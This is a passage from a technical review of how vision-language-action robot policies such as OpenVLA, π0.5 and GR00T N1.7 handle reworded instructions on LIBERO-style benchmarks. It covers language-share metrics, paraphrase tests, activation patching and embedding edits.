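The numbers don't support such a general conclusion. A policy that never used the instruction would succeed just as often when the instruction changed, but OpenVLA lost nearly two-thirds of its successes. The conclusion fits OpenVLA-OFT better, because its success rate on LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks that involve picking up different objects, hardly changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction.

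They then replaced both the instruction and the goal, for instance by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. This tendency is the stronger evidence that they disregarded the new instruction, because the low success rate alone could mean that they were unable to pick up the tomato sauce.

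Fei and colleagues write that removing the instruction significantly hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks. This is puzzling because the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal all start from the same scene, so only the instruction indicates which one to do. Without it, a policy that completes one task per attempt can't average more than 10% success across the ten.

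Results in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fit this limit. When every instruction was replaced with a generic command such as "do something", a modified π0 succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal. The same policy can appear to ignore language or rely on it, depending on the tasks in the test.

### How much of a score needs the instruction?

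Li and colleagues measured this dependence by giving the robot the instruction for a different task from the same group. They left the scene and the test for success unchanged, so a success meant that the robot had done the original task without being asked to. From the two success rates they calculated a language share:

language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

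On LIBERO-Spatial, where the tasks differ mainly in which of two black bowls to pick up, OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one. Its language share was (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. OpenVLA-OFT's share on LIBERO-Object was 2%, because it fetched the original object in 96% of attempts when the instruction named a different one.

The language share limits how far a paraphrase can lower a robot's score. If a paraphrase misleads the robot no more than a wrong instruction does, OpenVLA-OFT can lose only about 2 points on LIBERO-Object, however badly it handles language. Its stable score there is therefore not evidence of robustness.

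On LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 all scored zero with the wrong instruction, so their language shares were 100%. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered OpenVLA's score by 36.8 points, OpenVLA-OFT's by 10.4 and π0.5's by 7.2. The two newer models used the instruction and still followed most of the rewordings. On the other three groups, where paraphrases had no clear effect on π0.5, its language share ranged from 27% to 67%.

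The share is an upper estimate because a wrong instruction may also distract a robot that would have succeeded with no instruction. On LIBERO-Long, the robot can't carry out the wrong instruction in the scene it is given, so failure there could reflect confusion.

### ACT and π0.5 with four kinds of changed instruction

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared four changes to the instruction: paraphrasing it, removing it, replacing it with another task's instruction, and replacing it with random English words. They tested each change on the same 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two, with 200 attempts per task under each condition. The two policies were π0.5 and ACT (Action Chunking Transformers), a smaller model that learned only from the benchmark's own demonstrations.

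None of the four changes made much difference to ACT. Morgan and colleagues suggest that it ignores the instruction, and the results support this, because ACT kept doing the original task about as well when given another task's instruction. In a test with only paraphrases, ACT would have appeared far more robust than π0.5.

On the two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost more as the instruction moved further from the one in training.

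| Instruction given to π0.5, two arms | Relative change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −63.6% |
| None | −72.2% |
| Another task's instruction | −87.8% |
| Random English words | −91.2% |

π0.5's language share here was 87.8% by Li and colleagues' formula. The paraphrase removed 63.6 / 87.8, or about 72%, of the success that depended on the instruction, compared with 7% on LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 used the instruction in both studies, but rewording reduced that part of its success much more in this one. Its average success rate on these tasks was also low, at 12.6% before any change.

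For paraphrases, Morgan and colleagues also report changes of −19.16% for π0.5 with one arm and −24.0% with two. These are most likely percentage points, because the paper's chart of these changes shows success rates not divided by the starting rate. The text calls them percent changes, which makes them seem to contradict the −63.6%. That figure is a relative change and covers all the two-armed tasks, while the chart averages only tasks with a starting success rate of 10% or more.

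The arithmetic supports this reading. An average of 12.6% can't drop by 24 points, so the tasks that showed this drop must have started higher. If 24 points is 63.6% of the starting rate, that rate was about 38%. Four tasks at 38% and eight near zero would give an average of 12.6% over all twelve. The paper gives no relative figure for paraphrases in one-arm tasks, so the −19.16 points can't be compared with the −63.6%. ACT's changes under paraphrase, −0.28 and −0.57, are negligible on either reading.

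### Which rewordings do the damage?

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds its test on LIBERO-Goal, where a robot can't tell the task from the picture. The test changes how an instruction describes the action, how it names the object, or both.

| What changes | Example for "Turn on the stove" |
|---|---|
| Word added to the object | "Turn on the gas stove" |
| Object renamed | "Turn on the cooktop" |
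| Action reworded | "Fire up the stove" |
| Sentence restructured | "Go to the stove and turn it on" |
| Indirect request | "Could you turn on the stove?" |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" |

Including the original wording, the test has 11 ways to express the action and 4 ways to name the object, which gives 43 combinations besides the unchanged instruction. Most combinations have roughly 100 examples, for a total of 4,092 instructions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that 870 of these change only the action, 259 change only the object and 2,963 change both.

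Kim and colleagues tested seven versions of five VLAs, none of which had trained on these paraphrases. The "object name kept" results include instructions that add a word to the name, as in "gas stove".

| Success rate (%) | Original | All rewordings | Object name kept | Object renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
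| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
| π0.5, language and vision parts frozen in finetuning | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

Rewording lowered the success rate by 22.8 to 51.9 points overall. The rate was 20 to 51 points lower when the object had a new name than when it kept the old one, which is consistent with the large swings Watts and Cui found from single nouns. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't help. Kim and colleagues suggest that a tabletop robot has only a few possible actions per object, so it can often identify the action from an unfamiliar phrase, while people use far more varied names for objects.

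Renaming objects also explains why Li and colleagues found much smaller drops than Kim and colleagues on the same tasks. Li and colleagues' paraphrases left every reference to an object unchanged. When Kim and colleagues kept the object name, OpenVLA-OFT lost about 8 points and π0.5 about 9, close to Li and colleagues' 10.4 and 7.2.

Indirect wording also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% across the models when the description of the action stayed the same to about 48% for questions and hints. Some of these instructions are doubtful paraphrases, though. "Is the stove heating up?" could be a request to turn it on, but a person might reasonably just answer the question.

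To see how the robots failed, Kim and colleagues averaged the paths of successful attempts at each task and measured how far each failed path was from that average. They used dynamic time warping, which matches up two paths even if one is slower. They classed a failure as a wrong plan if its path was further from the average than every successful path. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures met this definition, so the arm usually went somewhere else rather than just fumbling the grasp. The measure doesn't identify which object the arm went to.

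The scores can't come from ignoring the instruction, since a policy that did so would score at most about 10% on LIBERO-Goal, and the lowest of the seven scores was 39.1%. But they don't measure what the same policies do when the picture is enough to identify the task.

### Visual and wording robustness give different rankings

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models through LIBERO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para, three times each. Two of the models, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models.

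| Success rate (%) | LIBERO | Six non-language changes, LIBERO-Plus | Rewritten instructions, LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 80.5 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 78.8 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9 | 75.1 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 70.7 | 67.0 | 51.2 |

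The models' scores differed by at most 1.6 points on ordinary LIBERO tasks but by up to 31 points on LIBERO-Para. π0.5, which coped best with the non-language changes, came fourth on LIBERO-Para, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.09, where 1 would mean identical orders. This shows that a visual robustness score is a poor substitute for a wording test. It doesn't establish that the two abilities are unrelated, because with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

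The two wording tests also produce different rankings, with a correlation of 0.60 between them. Cosmos Policy came second with LIBERO-Plus's rewritten instructions and fifth on LIBERO-Para. Part of the reason may be that LIBERO-Plus includes many tasks a robot can identify from the picture. The tests also reword instructions differently, and Wang and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

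Only the runs of π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM met the study's standard for strict comparison. Of these, π0.5 led by 10 points on the non-language changes, and GR00T N1.7 led by 3 points on LIBERO-Para. The LIBERO-Para scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within half a point of those Kim and colleagues reported, so the test's results appear to be reproducible.

### What a sound wording test needs

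These studies point to four requirements:

- **An open choice of task.** The scene must allow several tasks the robot has learned, so that the picture doesn't reveal which one the person wants.
- **Checked paraphrases.** People should confirm that each one asks for the same result, and some should rename the object.
- **Another task's instruction.** The robot should receive it from the same starting positions, and the researchers should record which task it carries out.
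- **Separate results.** An average over all tasks can hide the ones on which the instruction makes no difference.

Testing a robot with nonsense or missing instructions is useful, but it can't replace testing it with another task's instruction. A small test in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* comes close to this design. It uses the same 100 starting states on LIBERO-Goal for the original instruction, a handwritten paraphrase and the next task's instruction, but it has only one paraphrase per task.

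The best-supported claim of robustness is Li and colleagues' result for OpenVLA after training on varied phrasings. On LIBERO-Goal, the drop in success caused by paraphrasing shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0, and success with the wrong instruction stayed at zero. On LIBERO-Spatial, where paraphrasing no longer reduced success, the language share remained 97%. The policy had become less sensitive to wording without starting to ignore the instruction. This result covers only paraphrases that keep the object's name, and some of those may have changed the task. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the robot carried out the wrong instruction it received. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are moderately robust on LIBERO-Goal even without this training, with the same limits on the evidence.

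ACT's steady scores in Colosseum V2 and OpenVLA-OFT's on LIBERO-Object don't show that either policy follows instructions, because both did the original task when the instruction asked for another. Other claims have not been tested this way. *APT* (2026) infers "reliable instruction following" partly from a 77.6% success rate with LIBERO-Plus's rewritten instructions, but that score combines tasks that require the instruction with tasks that don't. VIMA's near-perfect scores on one of Wu and colleagues' early tasks are also inconclusive, because it did just as well with rewordings intended to change the meaning.

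## How the token interface contributes to both failures

A robot controlled by a language model receives its instructions as tokens, and some robots produce their movements as tokens too. "Stove" and "hot plate" enter the model as different tokens even when they refer to the same object, so a model that has linked a movement to one term may not link it to the other. A coordinate such as 0.79 enters as a few digits, and a model that handles distances as text may output a point the arm can't reach.

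### How a coordinate becomes tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses the number to look up a row of values in its embedding table, and all later calculations start from that row. The table in π0.5 has 257,152 rows of 2,048 values each (Zhang, Wang and Lin, *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, 2026). Training sets those values. The vocabulary numbers are only labels, so two pieces with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common.

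Coordinates go through the same process. Depending on the tokenizer, 0.79 might become "0", ".", "7" and "9", or "0", "." and "79". Suppose an arm is reaching for a point 0.79 m away:

| Other distance | Digits that differ from 0.79 | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 2 | 1 cm |
| 0.19 m | 1 | 60 cm |

The number 0.79 shares more digits with 0.19 than with 0.80, though it is much closer in value to 0.80. Motor software stores these values as quantities and can subtract one from another. A language model has to learn from examples that the first decimal place counts ten times as much as the second, and that 0.79 and 0.80 are close. To reject the target that was out of the two-link arm's reach, the model would also have to use two such coordinates to calculate a distance.

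Models can learn some of what coordinates represent. The small planner that Ji and colleagues trained on reach and collisions learned to solve most flat tasks while still reading and writing coordinates as text. The claim by Źróbek and colleagues that many planners treat coordinates as "mere text" is therefore too strong if it means that a model can't learn what the digits stand for. Text doesn't supply distances automatically, so how well a model handles them depends on its training.

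### Movements as tokens or as continuous numbers

RT-2 and the original OpenVLA also write their movements as tokens. They divide the range of each number in a movement into 256 equal bins, and the model outputs the bin's token. Over a range of 1 m, each bin is 3.9 mm wide, so the rounding error is at most about 2 mm if the robot moves to the centre of the bin. A single movement usually covers much less than a metre, and over a range of 10 cm the bins are 0.39 mm wide. Rounding errors this small could matter when inserting a tight-fitting peg, but they can't send an arm to a plate instead of a stove.

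The way these models learn to choose a bin may matter more. Suppose the correct bin is 140, and two models each give it half their probability. The first gives the rest to bin 141, and the second gives the rest to bin 10. The usual training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct bin, so both models receive a penalty of 0.69. Over a 1 m range, however, the first model's wrong answer is off by 3.9 mm and the second's by about 51 cm. The penalty ignores the distance between bins, so the model has to learn from the demonstrations which bins are close together.

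π0 avoids movement tokens. Fang and colleagues describe its design as a VLM joined to a separate network for actions, which learns by flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × movement

Here t is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the image and the instruction, and learns to predict movement − noise, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from random numbers and follows its predictions in small steps. If the random start is 0.9 cm and the right movement is 0.3 cm, the direction is −0.6 cm, and ten steps of −0.06 cm lead to 0.3 cm. The version of π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues studied uses ten such steps to produce ten future movements, and the robot carries out five before it takes a new picture.

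Flow matching penalizes the squared error, so a 2 cm miss incurs four times the penalty of a 1 cm miss. π0's training therefore accounts for distance in its movements but not in its instructions, which still arrive as tokens.

### Likely text and feasible actions

Next-token training uses the same kind of penalty for words. For a text of n tokens, the total is:

loss = −[ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2 | token 1) + … + ln p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

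Suppose a training text reads "put the soap in the washing machine", and treat "washing machine" as one token. A model that gives this token a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22, and a model that gives it 0.1 receives 2.30. Training therefore raises the probability of "washing machine" after "put the soap in the". No term in the formula depends on whether a particular house has a washing machine. A list of the objects in the room can lower the probability, but only as far as the model has learned to weight such lists over familiar phrases.

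Developers can also train for feasibility, as Ji and colleagues did when they rewarded only plans that stayed within the robot arms' limits. This requires a simulator or another program to check each plan, which ordinary text doesn't provide.

VLAs learn from recorded movements, which were all possible because a robot made them. But the penalty measures how closely a new movement matches the recorded one and has no term for a collision or an absent object. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from its usual place, the arm still closed its gripper there, as it had in training.

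*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) proposes that an instruction acts as a key that retrieves a stored path. A paraphrase usually leaves the required path unchanged, but swapping the positions of objects or changing the task requires a new one. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in at least 95% of attempts with the original wording and with paraphrases. Neither exceeded 18.2% after a swap or 11.0% with a changed task. This account could explain both failures, since an unfamiliar word might retrieve the wrong path and a stored path might lead to where an object used to be. However, the LIBERO-Object scores are weak evidence that the instruction retrieves the path, because a robot can often identify those tasks from the image alone.

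### Replacing one internal feature

A failed attempt does not show where in the model the error arose. Researchers can look for the source with activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* explains. They run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect and save its internal values. Then they repeat one run, replacing some of its values with those from the other. If the output changes, the replaced values carry information that affects the behaviour.

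Yin and Zhang used this method in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* (August 2026), mainly on VLA-Adapter, a model with about half a billion parameters. Its language part, a version of Qwen, changes little during robot training. A separate action part with 24 computational blocks turns the language part's output, the image and the robot's state into movements. They ran the tests on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task.

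Yin and Zhang ran an original instruction and a paraphrase under identical conditions. In the paraphrase run, they replaced the language feature entering the last of the 24 blocks with the feature from the original instruction, and left everything else alone. They measured the effect on the movements as:

recovery = 1 − (distance from patched to original movement) / (distance from paraphrase to original movement)

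The recovery was 96.8%, so 3.2% of the difference in movements remained. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. The paper doesn't state the number of attempts, but both percentages are possible only with at least 25. With 25, the margin of error on the 36-point gain would be about 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When Yin and Zhang inserted the feature of a different task, the movements shifted towards that task, so the last block responds to the feature's content and the improvement was not a side effect of disturbing the model.

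They conclude that the task's meaning survives the language part and that the action part misuses it. The replacement doesn't establish this by itself, because it brings in the correct feature from outside. It shows that the action part can do the task when it receives a familiar feature. Two other tests provide better evidence that the paraphrase's own feature contained the right task:

- On 100 camera frames, they compared the movement produced by each paraphrase with the movements produced by all ten original instructions. The closest match was the correct task in 67.5% of cases for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5. Guessing would give 10%.
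- They used eight tasks to find 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifts VLA-Adapter's feature, then removed those directions for the other two tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% in 20 attempts. Removing 32 random directions left the difference in movements as large as before.

The second test only removes information, so what remained of the paraphrase's feature must have been enough to identify the task. The language part therefore preserved the paraphrase's meaning in many failed attempts, although VLA-Adapter's movement was closest to a wrong task in about a third of the comparisons.

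It is less clear why the action part misreads the shifted feature. Yin and Zhang blame how the language part mixes the instruction with the current image. When they gave the language part a fixed dummy image, while the action part still received the real image through another route, VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. A fixed photograph helped only half as much, so the choice of image mattered too. The action part may also misread the feature because it had trained on ten sentences and had never received any other feature for those tasks.

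The same replacement worked much less well in other models. The best single layer recovered 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, which suggests that these models spread the information over many layers. The 96.8% result reflects VLA-Adapter's design and can't be generalized to other VLAs.

As a fix, Yin and Zhang sent the instruction through T5, an older language model that never receives the image, and trained a new action part on the ten original instructions. VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Para rose to 70.9% and SmolVLA's rose from 4.5% to 49.1%, while π0.5, which started higher, gained only 2 points. T5 also receives tokens, so a different way of processing them was enough for these gains, without paraphrases in the robot training.

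### Reaching the right object and finishing the task

Fang and colleagues measured the stage at which attempts fail without examining the model's internals. They scored whether the gripper came close to the right object at any point, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot finished the task. The table gives each rate before and after they replaced the verb with a less common one.

| Model | Output | Reached the right object (%) | Grasped it (%) | Finished (%) |
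|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, finetuned | Continuous | 99.0 to 88.9 | 77.8 to 63.9 | 47.6 to 38.5 |
| π0, finetuned with rephrasings | Continuous | 98.6 to 98.6 | 77.1 to 74.3 | 56.6 to 45.1 |
| Magma | Tokens | 96.5 to 90.6 | 57.6 to 56.6 | 29.2 to 27.1 |
| SpatialVLA | Tokens | 100 to 52.1 | 59.4 to 38.5 | 39.6 to 29.2 |

After training on rephrasings, π0 reached the right object as often with the new verbs as with the old ones, but its completion rate was 11.5 percentage points lower. The percentages fit 288 attempts per cell, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points on that drop. Some of the failures caused by rewording therefore happen after the arm has found its object. With SpatialVLA, by contrast, nearly half of the attempts no longer reached the right object.

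Fang and colleagues call the general pattern an "intention-action gap". But approaching an object is weak evidence of intention, because the original SIMPLER scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. A robot that always approached the movable object would score well without understanding the verb. When the researchers added distracting objects and described the target indirectly, as in "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, the finetuned π0 reached the right object in only 38.9% of attempts.

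In *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026) used a scene that does require a choice. It contains two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction says which to pick up. They gave GR00T N1.7 synonyms for the cabinet that were missing from its training instructions, and also made-up words.

| Word used for the cabinet | Attempts | Reached the right bowl | Finished |
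|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Five synonyms, such as "dresser" | 250 | 223 | 169 |
| Three made-up words | 150 | 4 | 2 |

The arm went to the right bowl 89% of the time with synonyms and almost never with made-up words, so the synonyms' meaning must have affected the choice. But only 67.6% of the attempts with synonyms succeeded. The arm never went to the other bowl in the 81 failures, and in 54 of them it came within 10 cm of the right one. For the bowl on the stove, four of the five synonyms did about as well as "stove", but the fifth, "hotplate", succeeded in only 31 of 50 attempts.

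Kurihara and Sunamoto then patched the model on either side of its connector, the layers between the VLM and the part that generates movements. When they replaced the landmark word's values with those of the other landmark before the connector, the arm went to the other bowl in all 100 attempts. The same replacement after the connector redirected the arm only once. By that point, the information about which bowl to choose had spread to the values for the image and the rest of the sentence.

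Kurihara and Sunamoto also finetuned the model on a few alternative names for the landmarks. In three training runs, its success rate with cabinet synonyms it had not been trained on rose to between 98.5% and 100%, compared with 61.5% to 65% after the same training with the original wording. Varying the verbs instead made no clear difference. Training only the connector was enough to produce the improvement. They do not claim that the connector causes the failure, and their result covers one model and one pair of tasks.

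### Editing the entries for single words

Zhang and colleagues intervened at the other end of the model, in the embedding table. They had GPT-6 Astra inspect π0.5's weights and test its ideas in practice runs in a simulator, without any further training of the robot model. In three separate sessions, Astra decided to move the rows of certain words towards those of familiar ones, for instance "cooker" towards "stove":

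new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × familiar row

With α at 0.5 the new row is halfway between the two, and with α at 1 it is a copy of the familiar row. Zhang and colleagues then tested each edited model on 765 paraphrases that Astra had not had access to.

| Session | Rows changed | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Failures repaired | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 32 | 8 |
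| B | 20 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 18 | 5 |
| C | 65 | 86.3 | 92.0 | 48 | 4 |

Even the smallest gain, 1.7 points, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). The largest gain came from changing less than 0.004% of the model's parameters. In one attempt, the original model picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". After the edit in session C, it turned on the stove. The original model already had the skill to turn on the stove, but the unfamiliar wording had triggered a different skill.

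Outcomes changed only on paraphrases that contained an edited word piece, because the model never looks up an edited row for other instructions. Moving the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions left success at 85.2%, so the direction of the move mattered. Replacing the rows completely with the familiar ones gave 90.5%, which is not clearly different from 92.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from what is in effect a list of synonyms, similar to the rules that Watts and Cui used to reword requests.

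An earlier test had found no clear effect. On 200 paraphrases, the original model succeeded 181 times and the edited versions 182, 184 and 185 times. The original model failed only 19 times, so the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points. A similar edit to FastWAM, which scored lowest in Wang and colleagues' wording tests, changed its success rate from 60.5% to 59.5%, and Astra withdrew that edit.

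Session C repaired 48 of π0.5's 105 failures on the paraphrases. This is the most direct evidence that the entries for individual tokens contribute to sensitivity to wording. It doesn't prove that the entries are faulty, because a change at the input can compensate for a weakness further on. For "activate the cooktop", the edit from session B brought the movement much closer to the one for a familiar stove instruction, but moved the language part's final feature more than three times further from that instruction's feature. Researchers have repaired wording failures at the embedding table, the connector and the last action block, so a successful repair doesn't show where the failure begins.

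### Are tokens necessary for the failures?

Models can be sensitive to wording without using discrete movement tokens. VLA-Adapter, π0.5 and SmolVLA all produce continuous movements, and their scores fell by between about 20 and 68 points when instructions were reworded in Yin and Zhang's tests. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, π0 lost a larger share of its successes to rewritten instructions than π0-FAST, a related model that outputs movement tokens. The original OpenVLA, which also uses tokens, lost far more than its successor with continuous movements, but the successor differs in several other ways. These comparisons show no consistent advantage for either output format.

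In *CoBoVLA*, Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) found an advantage for discrete symbols, though at a different point in the model. CoBoVLA's text encoder turns an instruction into six codes, each chosen from 32 possibilities. A planner turns those codes and the camera images into codes for movements, and a final network carries out the movements without receiving any words. If two phrasings produce the same six codes, the rest of the system can't tell them apart. With these codes, the robot succeeded in 77% of 200 attempts with paraphrases, compared with 65.5% when the planner received the continuous values that the codes are made from. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference may be due to variation between training runs.

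Arora and colleagues also used the codes to separate misunderstandings from errors in carrying out the task. Success on LIBERO-Para was 91.0% when the text encoder produced the right codes, almost the same as with the original wording, but only 27.2% when it didn't. For one instruction, replacing "cabinet" with "sideboard" caused 32 of 34 paraphrases to be encoded as an instruction to put the bowl on the plate. Misunderstandings accounted for 59.7% of all CoBoVLA's failures on paraphrases. In VLA-Adapter and GR00T N1.7, by contrast, much of the trouble arose after the instruction had been interpreted correctly. The point of failure therefore depends on the model, and the difference may come from CoBoVLA's small text encoder, which has 38 million parameters.

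Language models can produce valid plans from text input, since GPT-5 solved every complete text map it received. Those maps were small grids where the coordinates of neighbouring cells differ by one, so they are weak evidence about continuous coordinates. On the lockbox, o1 received the exact position of every joint as text and still misread the outcomes of its own moves. None of these studies gave the same planner the same coordinates both as digits and as continuous quantities, so the effect of digit tokens on impossible commands is plausible but unmeasured.

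Changing the words in an instruction changes its tokens, and so does capitalizing a letter, as in Watts and Cui's 44-point difference between "pepsi" and "Pepsi". How much the change matters depends on whether the rest of the model has learned in training to treat the two versions alike.

### Other causes of the failures

Four other explanations compete with the token interface, and some have much more direct evidence behind them.

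| Possible cause | Failure it could explain | How directly researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as digit tokens | Positions out of reach | No comparison isolates it |
| Movements as tokens | Imprecise movements | Only comparisons between models that also differ in other ways |
| Entries for individual words | Sensitivity to wording | Directly, by editing them in π0.5 |
| Few phrasings in robot data | Sensitivity to wording | Directly, by training the same model with and without more phrasings |
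| Finetuning that weakens language ability | Sensitivity to wording | Partly, by freezing the language part |
| Lost scene information | Impossible plans | Directly for mazes, less so for robots |
| No feasibility check | Impossible plans that reach the robot | Directly, by adding or removing a check |

**Few phrasings** has the strongest support as a cause of sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that training on varied instructions removed OpenVLA's drop in performance on paraphrased instructions. In another controlled experiment, training with varied names for the cabinet nearly eliminated GR00T N1.7's failures with unseen synonyms. But more phrasings aren't always enough. Arora and colleagues finetuned SmolVLA on 27,222 machine-written paraphrases and raised its success on LIBERO-Para from 8% to 36.5%, but its success on the original instructions fell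 by 16 points. Yin and Zhang's repair shows that a change of design can also help without new phrasings, although T5 had already been trained on a large amount of varied text.

**Finetuning** on robot data could weaken a model's command of language by overwriting what the VLM had learned. Fang and colleagues favour this explanation. They questioned PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, about the instructions and objects in their tests, and found that it understood them considerably better than π0's behaviour suggested. But PaliGemma was answering questions while π0 was moving an arm, so the comparison doesn't directly measure what finetuning changed. They also suggest that Magma coped better with new verbs because it was trained on ordinary images and text alongside robot data.

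Overwriting of the VLM during finetuning does not seem to be the main cause, because models with a frozen VLM are still sensitive to wording. GR00T N1.7's VLM was frozen when the model learned the LIBERO tasks, and the model still failed on about a third of its attempts with synonyms for the cabinet. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a π0.5 with frozen language and vision parts did much worse on paraphrases than the ordinary version. These results don't rule out damage from earlier robot training. Even when the VLM is frozen, the action part still has to learn how to use what the VLM produces.

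**Lost scene information** explains some impossible plans. As Źróbek and colleagues point out, an LLM without a camera depends on other software to describe the room. It can't account for a post or a joint limit that the description leaves out. In the clearest test, Claude Opus 4.7 solved almost three times as many mazes from correct text as from pictures. But missing information doesn't explain why household planners included nonexistent washing machines in their plans, since they had a list of the objects present.

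**The lack of a feasibility check** lets an impossible plan reach the motors, whatever produced it. When Ahn and colleagues removed SayCan's feasibility check, its value function, far fewer plans were correct on instructions that depended on the state of the robot and kitchen. Such a check does little to reduce sensitivity to wording. When π0.5 picked up the plate instead of turning on the stove, every movement was within the arm's reach, so a feasibility check alone would have allowed them.
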